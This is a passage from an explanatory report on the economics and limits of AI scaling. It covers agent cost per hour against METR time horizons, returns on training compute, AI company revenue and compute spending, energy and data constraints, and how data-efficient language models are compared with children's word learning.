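If an agent's horizon and its cost per task both triple, its hourly cost stays the same, so it is no cheaper or more expensive compared with a person. If its cost per task grows faster than its horizon, it becomes less competitive with a person on cost, even though it can complete longer tasks.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, rises with the spending limit per task. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near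 the top of the curves. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. The cost for o3 was $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that economical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which was unusually expensive.

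A later analysis of METR's data on individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of each successful run with the cost of a person doing the same task. Near each model's 50% horizon, successful runs by current models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share had not risen from one generation to the next. Relative to human labor, successful runs cost no more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

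The two results differ mainly because one uses a spending limit and the other uses typical spending. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, yet its fitted horizon reaches that range only when the limit is above $10. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on much longer tasks raise it, and those successes need a high limit. Dividing the limit by the horizon in effect prices a two-hour task like the hardest four-hour task. By this analysis, Ord's method overstates the hourly cost of typical successful work by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

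Counting only successes makes agents look cheaper than they are, because they may succeed mostly on tasks that need few tokens, and because the customer also pays for failures. If half of the attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success rises from 3% of the human cost to 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Including failed runs noticeably raised the figures for o1 and o3 but produced no upward trend across models.

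A test with spending limits avoids part of this problem and bears more directly on Ord's claim. It recalculated horizons by requiring a model to have at least a 50% chance of completing a task while staying within a set share of the human cost. Horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a limit and with limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost. If heavy spending had driven the trend, the tighter limits should have slowed it considerably. On this evidence, Ord is probably wrong about the trend up to early 2026, although he is right that the highest published horizons can require budgets far above those for ordinary tasks.

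The analysis estimated costs from token counts and list prices, and METR ran different models with different supporting software, which affects token use. It also provides little evidence about tasks longer than 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR could resolve most of the disagreement by running successive models with the same software at several spending limits and publishing the actual cost of every attempt, including failures. Ord has asked METR for a similar analysis, with hourly costs plotted against release dates. For long tasks, the results would also need to include the time people spend checking the work, which token prices exclude.

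## Returns in money, and how long spending can grow

A tenfold increase in compute can pay for itself even if it improves a model only slightly, provided customers will pay far more for the better model. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which leads to much more use. He also argues that equal steps in intelligence bring "super-exponential" growth in value, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

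### When value outruns cost

Let R be the resources spent and A the resulting ability, and suppose that each extra point of ability multiplies the value V by m:

A = log₁₀ R

V = v × m^A = v × R^(log₁₀ m)

Here v is the value when R is 1. Each point of ability multiplies cost by ten, so value keeps up with cost only if m is at least 10. If m is smaller, value can grow exponentially with ability and still fall behind:

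| Points of ability gained | Cost | Value if every point triples it | Value if successive points multiply it by 3, 10, 30 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | 90,000 |

In the last column, value grows super-exponentially, as Altman claims it does. Value overtakes cost at the fourth point, but investors first have to finance three steps that lose money. Cheaper chips somewhat reduce the m required. At recent growth rates, ten times the training compute costs about six times as much, so m has to exceed 6.

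Altman offers no data for super-exponential value, and as the head of a company that depends on investors, he has an interest in the claim. It also can't hold indefinitely, because the world economy produces only a little over $100 trillion a year. The falling prices he describes can limit revenue too. If the price of a model's abilities falls tenfold a year and customers use the same amount, the model's lifetime revenue is 1 ÷ ln 10, or 0.43, times its initial yearly revenue, about five months' worth at the starting rate. To earn more, the developer needs usage to grow quickly as the price falls.

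CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. By its figures, increasing the compute budget of a program-writing model from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%, and even a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 90%. Users had already beaten those pass rates by finding better ways to apply existing models. CSET still thinks shrinking gains may justify rising costs, because a small improvement can sometimes give a model a valuable ability.

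### What more compute is worth to a professional

An experiment can estimate m for particular kinds of work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks, which included revising a financial report and analyzing a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

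Having a model raised base earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. The gains from more training compute were much smaller. Ten times the compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, and each year of progress in compute and methods combined was associated with 8% less.

Merali estimated how much of the yearly gain came from compute by combining the effect of a tenfold increase in compute with its growth over the period, about sixfold a year. This attributed 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points to compute and the remaining 3.5 to methods. The paper reports the shares as 56% and 44%, although 4.8 and 3.5 points work out to 58% and 42%.

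The split is much less certain than it looks. The yearly trend is statistically significant, but the effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Merali also estimated the effect of compute without holding release date fixed. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the compute estimate probably includes some of the effect of better methods.

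*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial with 300 professional translators and 1,800 tasks, found larger effects. Translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute when they used a model trained with ten times the compute. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones.

For one worker, m is about 1.06 to 1.16, far below 6. But a developer pays for a training run once and can sell the model to millions of people. Suppose ten million professionals cost their employers $100,000 a year each and spend half their time on tasks like Merali's. A 6% saving on those tasks is worth $3,000 per person, or $30 billion in total, each year. Starting from a run that costs $1.1 billion, three successive tenfold increases in compute would cost about $7 billion, $40 billion and $240 billion. If the developer could collect the whole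 saving, the first increase would pay for itself in three months, the second in 16 months and the third in eight years, by which time the model would be long obsolete. If the cost of the research behind each run is included, even the first could take more than two years. Having many users can make up for a small m for a while, but each step needs about six times as many users as the last.

Merali also found that the gains can be lost when people edit the models' work. On analytical tasks, the models' unedited answers improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People using the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. An employer who let the best models work alone would have had a much better return on compute than one who gave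 them to staff as assistants.

AI may raise earnings less on work that requires other software. It raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks such as making slides or scheduling charts. The participants could use only a text chatbot, so this result probably understates what current agents can do.

Merali extrapolates from the 8% yearly saving to a gain of about 20% in US productivity over ten years, treating the fifth year as typical of the decade. At the experiment's rate of growth, training compute would have to be more than 8,000 times larger by that fifth year.

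### What the companies earn and spend

Company accounts include every use of AI, and Anthropic's have looked much better than Merali's percentages would suggest. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without these charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

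The investor research site Sacra calculates that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Together these imply:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
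|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by about $3 for every extra dollar spent on compute. Between the second and third, it rose by only about $1.25, before other costs. Over the full year, revenue grew 12-fold while compute spending grew perhaps sixfold, which looks like the increasing returns that Altman describes. In the latest quarter, however, compute spending grew faster than revenue, by 77% compared with 47%.

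One quarter is a short period, and Anthropic blames the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. Nolan also reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic has agreed to spend far more in the coming years, about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at that rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

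The risk is that these payments are fixed, while revenue can fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, and margins would suffer if demand slowed. Anthropic can absorb some bad quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Of its $104 billion net loss over nine months, $94 billion is an accounting charge related to financing.

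OpenAI's position was weaker in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's accounts, with revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing that year, so it earned roughly $0.80 in revenue per dollar of compute. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and would need about $41 billion in revenue to keep that ratio.

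The large cloud companies take most of the risk on buildings and chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI chips and data centers would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. Part of their AI revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding the revenue of cloud companies to that of AI developers would count that money twice.

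### Why revenue is not the return on training

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year, although its chief architect says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Better methods, RL, coding products and sales all contributed to that growth, so dividing revenue by training compute doesn't give the return on that compute.

Revenue growth also causes compute growth. A company with more customers needs more chips to serve them, so revenue and compute would rise together even if larger training runs added nothing to revenue. Some customers would also have paid for last year's model if no better one existed, though nobody outside the company can observe how many.

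A developer's revenue also depends on how good its rivals' models are. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users disliking several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If customers mostly buy the best model, a small lead in ability can be worth billions, but the leader can lose that revenue when a competitor releases its next model. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure of AI capabilities, because continued scaling depends on it, and ask for more research on how it grows with compute. A developer could provide some of the evidence by offering similar customers either an old or a new model at random and comparing how much each group spends.

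### How long a lead lasts

The value of being ahead depends on how long the advantage survives. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of it. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with one who starts at the same budget and raises it 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from the same progress in chips, which is 1.4-fold a year, and in methods, which is 2.8-fold. The gap between their losses after t years is

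gap = A × C₀^−α × [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

C₀ is the compute of the first run, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The constants A = 1,070 and α = 0.155 come from a fit like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. With these values, the formula gives:

| Years | Larger budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
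| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both losses approach the same floor. In the last row, the larger developer would spend about as much as the world produces in a year for an advantage of 0.01 nats. It would have stopped long before that, which strengthens the case for convergence.

But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that progress in methods reaches everyone, though leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. Another is that both developers' models learn to predict the same kind of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their analysis applies to RL or to training on synthetic data. The timing also depends on the exponent. If it is close to the 2020 scaling law's, the peak comes after roughly ten years.

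Their evidence from real models is mixed. On the MMLU-Pro test, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, says that extra spending will eventually stop delivering meaningful gains, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

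The choice of measure matters even more, because a developer's lead can shrink when measured by loss but keep growing when measured by task length. In a follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier authors, conclude that outspending rivals gives a developer a temporary advantage if its customers only need work that is good enough. The advantage can last if customers keep paying for longer or harder tasks. The commercial case for ever larger runs therefore depends on how much of the market each type of customer makes up.

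### Why steady progress needs exponential spending

If ability is the logarithm of compute, the rate at which it improves is

dA/dt = k × (dC/dt) ÷ C

This depends only on compute's percentage growth, so a developer that adds the same number of chips every year will see progress slow down.

If the budget stayed constant, progress would slow but continue, because chips keep getting cheaper. Compute would grow about 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, so it would contribute about a quarter as much to progress (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5). If methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a little over half the pace on a logarithmic scale. But methods might improve more slowly than that, because researchers need compute to test them.

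### What could stop the growth

Money is the clearest limit. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from $1.1 billion in 2025, it would reach about $580 billion in 2030. If final runs still used a tenth of a company's research compute, that company's research would then cost nearly $6 trillion a year, about 5% of current world output.

The leading developers have so far expanded their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world total, and continuing to quadruple would require more than doubling investment every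 year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. The price of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply.

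Data centers limit the size of a single training run. The largest known data center, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At a quarter of peak speed, it could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, six times Grok 4's training compute. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run at that date would need 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times what Hyperion could do. Developers could close the gap by training for longer or across several sites, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030.

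Building a data center that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million US homes, now takes about two years. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027. If its capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. Growth at that rate has to end before then, although more efficient chips will let compute grow faster than power.

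Longer runs have also contributed to growth, and this source may run out soon. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months waste money. The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose that these improve at a combined continuous rate k and that the developer fixes both when the run begins. For a run of length T that must end on a given date,

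effective compute ∝ T × e^(−kT)

This is largest when T = 1/k. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, k is ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. They would reach the limit sooner if methods improved faster, since at sixfold a year the best length would be under six months.

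Once training runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more and better chips. If longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4 to the fivefold yearly growth, the remaining growth is 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, which would leave 2.9-fold.

Text may run short as well. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40 trillion tokens. At the usual growth rate, runs would reach 10²⁹ FLOP a little over three years later and need nearly 600 trillion tokens, about 37 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Developers can repeat text, generate synthetic data or put more compute into RL, so a shortage of text would probably reduce the returns to pretraining before it stopped the growth of compute. Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress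 before 2030.

### What slower growth would do to time horizons

A slowdown in compute could reduce progress in two ways, because companies use compute both to train models and to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine the two effects. They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. Compute and OpenAI's time horizons had both grown at steady exponential rates up to 2025, and from this they derive

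future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are logarithmic growth rates. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test the assumption that more compute lengthens horizons at a steady rate, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose roughly as the 0.45th power of training compute, though most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores and the curve flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. At that rate, a fivefold annual increase in compute would alone make horizons about 2.1 times as long each year. That is much faster than the 1.33-fold annual growth that would follow if errors on tasks fell only as fast as the reducible loss, but well short of the 3.3- to eightfold growth in METR's trends.

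The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued, and an 80% horizon of the same length is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may indicate, a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two.

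Models released in 2026 have already passed this forecast's starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven, so models could reach a one-month horizon before compute growth starts to slow. These dates extend METR's trend into a range where its measurements are unreliable. An 80% horizon of one month would take another two or three doublings, and a slowdown is more likely to delay it.

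The forecast's most doubtful assumption is that research labor doesn't limit progress in methods. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. They did not account for AI systems doing research, and METR now credits AI assistance with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A slowdown in spending will delay progress by less than they predict if AI systems can find better methods with the same experimental compute. But if every new idea still needs a large experiment, the delays could be about as long as predicted, though they would start from a higher level of ability.

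## How much data people and machines need

Developers may run short of text for pretraining, so the return on more compute depends partly on how much a model learns from each token. A child hears or reads fewer than about 100 million words by early adolescence, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens, over 100,000 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability because it compares how much data each learner gets, not how much each would need to reach the same skill. Even so, models seem to learn less than people do from the same number of words.

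Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. To compare two learners, A and B, choose a level of performance and divide the amounts of data they need to reach it:

sample efficiency of B relative to A = data that A needs ÷ data that B needs

If learner A needs a billion tokens to reach a certain loss and learner B needs 200 million, B is five times as sample-efficient at that loss. The ratio may differ at a different loss or for another skill.

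### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child takes in 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three estimates for the first five years, which together span 6 million to 60 million words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million by age three as a rough upper bound. A child who kept hearing words at the highest rate in that range would pass the usual figure of 100 million before age eight, so that figure is too low for some children, though probably by less than a factor of two.

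An English token is about three quarters of a word, so Llama 3.1-405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens are roughly 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times a child's 100 million. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its 2025 Qwen3 models, which would be about 270,000 times the child's total. Warstadt and colleagues describe a gap of three or four orders of magnitude, which better fits older models such as GPT-3, whose 300 billion tokens are about 2,000 times a child's words.

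The corrected Chinchilla formula gives some idea of how a standard model would do with a child's word count. After one pass through 100 million words, the loss due to limited data would be 2.2 nats, compared with 0.03 after 15.6 trillion tokens. (The formula comes from runs with at least 5 billion tokens, so the first number is only indicative.)

### What children see and do

Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated how much data reaches a child through the eyes. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers, and if each carries 10 bytes a second, the total is

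16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁶) × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

At two bytes per token, Llama 3.1's training text is about 3 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child would have received over 30 times as much data as the model. LeCun later used one byte per fiber, which brings the two totals much closer.

Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though, because an hour of looking at the same room is mostly repetition. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, made this point in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks that at five, he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, even though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't explain the whole gap in language.

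Researchers have used head cameras to test how much can be learned from a child's surroundings. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes the best-known recordings, called SAYCam. Three infants wore a camera for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age, producing 478 hours of video. No child contributed more than 200 hours, or about 2% of the time that child was awake. Earlier studies relied mostly on hand-made transcripts of one child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data, covering all three children. Models trained on any one child's recordings learned to match words with the things they refer to, so an ordinary neural network can learn some first words from a small part of one child's experience.

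*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that researchers shuffled the recordings and trained models on them repeatedly, whereas a child lives through each moment once and in order. The recordings also can't capture what it is like to handle things. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a test borrowed from infant research, in which a video model sees pairs of similar scenes, one of which includes a physically surprising event. A model that has learned the relevant physics should make a larger prediction error on the surprising scene. As the title suggests, watching may not be enough to learn this, and children also drop, push and stack objects themselves.

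*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models only on transcripts from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their knowledge of meanings and of the world improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text. One plausible reason is that adults seldom tell a toddler what the toddler can already see. If so, the senses may explain part of the gap in knowledge between children and models, but much less of the gap in grammar.

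### What evolution could have supplied

A newborn's brain already has much of its structure, so counting only the words heard since birth leaves out what the brain gained through evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in 2019, arguing that animals learn quickly largely because their genes build brains ready to learn the right things.

But the genome can't hold very much. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth 2 bits, or 750 megabytes in total. Zador compared this with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying the target of one takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, so genes can supply only general rules for wiring a brain. Llama 3.1-405B's parameters, at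 two bytes each, also take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome.

So evolution can't have given children anything like the contents of a training set. It could still have given them very good rules for learning, because such rules can be short. The program that defines a Transformer is tiny, yet in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Transformers needed up to 29 times less compute than an older design to reach the same loss.

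Sutskever thinks evolution probably explains much of people's skill at seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. It is less likely to explain their skill at mathematics and programming, which are recent. Since people learn these well too, he infers that they are better learners than machines in general. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because programming may draw on older abilities such as planning and language. Evolution also produced people's general learning ability, but engineers might be able to copy that ability if it comes from a short set of learning rules.

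### Breadth, and learning from a few examples

Reading Llama 3.1's training text at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take a person about 90,000 years. Much of that text teaches the model far more facts and languages than any person learns, so dividing the model's word count by a child's is a poor way to estimate how many words a model needs to learn, say, English grammar.

A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Models look much better when this is compared with an adult learning a card game in five minutes, because the adult also draws on decades of experience. But *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the mechanisms behind in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 20 to 40 times what a child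 hears by adolescence. What the model learns from a prompt is also lost when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

Children seem to become better learners much earlier. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In simplified form,

ln(odds that a child says a word) = constant + κ × ln(age) − difficulty of the word

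Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by 2^κ. If each word heard counted for the same amount at every age, κ would be 1 and the odds would double. Frank's estimates of κ are between 10.6 and 13.3, so going from 12 to 24 months multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times.

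Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1, meaning that each proportional increase in data removed the same share of the remaining error, as scaling laws predict, while the children's returns increased.

This is the most direct evidence of a real difference in learning, because the models and the children had similar words to learn from. The cause is less clear. Children's memory and processing speed mature during these years, and they use words they know to work out new ones. Some of the acceleration may come from toddlers getting better at speaking rather than at learning words, since parents reported the words a child said. Frank also notes that the evidence comes from statistical fit, not from an experiment on children.

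### Models trained on child-sized text

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, teams train language models on only 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, to see how much the models can learn. In the first competition, in 2023, the best models scored higher on its tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave their models simple text first, as one might with a child, but this mostly didn't help. Changing the model's design worked better.

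Those results understate the gap because teams could train their models on the same text as often as they liked. In 2025 the organizers limited the total number of words a model could see, counting repeats, to ten times the word budget. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer still came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. All of the models fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%, scores stayed below 60%.

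More data helped. The organizers' best model trained on 10 million words scored 57.3 on the language tests, and their best trained on 100 million scored 63.0, although the second model was also about four times as large. No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat 63.0. Adding pictures has been disappointing so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both text and images beat the organizers' models. The only such entry in 2025 did much worse than the organizers' models. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

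In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept both word limits for 2026 and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word public leaderboard on 8 September. Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, developed the model, which averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best model from another team. Most of that lead came from two measures of resemblance to human reading and word learning. On everyday physical reasoning, the ten models compared in the paper scored between 36.1 and 40.7, where guessing gives 37.5.

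The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the skill. Models can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child gets, but they learn very little about how the world works from the same amount.

### Getting more from the same text

If fresh text runs out, the simplest remedy is to use the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of repetition more directly. Suppose a model trains on U different tokens and sees D tokens in total, including repeats. If one pass over U* fresh tokens would have given the same loss, then

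value of a repeated token = (U* − U) ÷ (D − U)

For example, if four passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as 3.4 billion fresh ones, each repeated token is worth 2.4 ÷ 3, or 0.8 of a fresh one. Chai and Xiong find that a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens falls to one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where N is the number of parameters. This is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300. Eventually repetition does harm. With 500 million different tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes, and any further compute makes it worse. These were small models, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiments, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large ones.

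That limit also depends on the training recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and as much compute as anyone liked. With the usual settings, more passes or more parameters eventually raised the loss, because the models overfitted, or learned details of the training text that don't help with new text. Kim and colleagues made two changes:

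- They strengthened weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing large, to as much as 30 times the usual level. The loss then kept falling as models got bigger, toward an estimated limit of 3.43.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 300-million-parameter models, this lowered the limit to 3.34, and to 3.27 after they adjusted the settings.

Using larger models and combining more of them in an ensemble gave a result that the standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match. The full gain assumes unlimited compute, but some of it is practical. A single small model that learned from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In continued training of existing models on mathematical text, the method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard one did with 73 billion.

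qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain in pretraining. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the data cuts the data penalty by 57%. A tenfold saving is still small beside a gap of 100,000, and it takes a great deal of compute. The group had 180 parameters for every token of text, while a compute-optimal model has one for every 20 tokens. But it means that compute can partly replace data, so running short of fresh text would not reduce the return on compute to zero.

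### Whether models generalize worse than people

Sutskever's broader claim is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and says that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also describes a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that developers choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, which would help explain why high scores have not had a larger economic effect.

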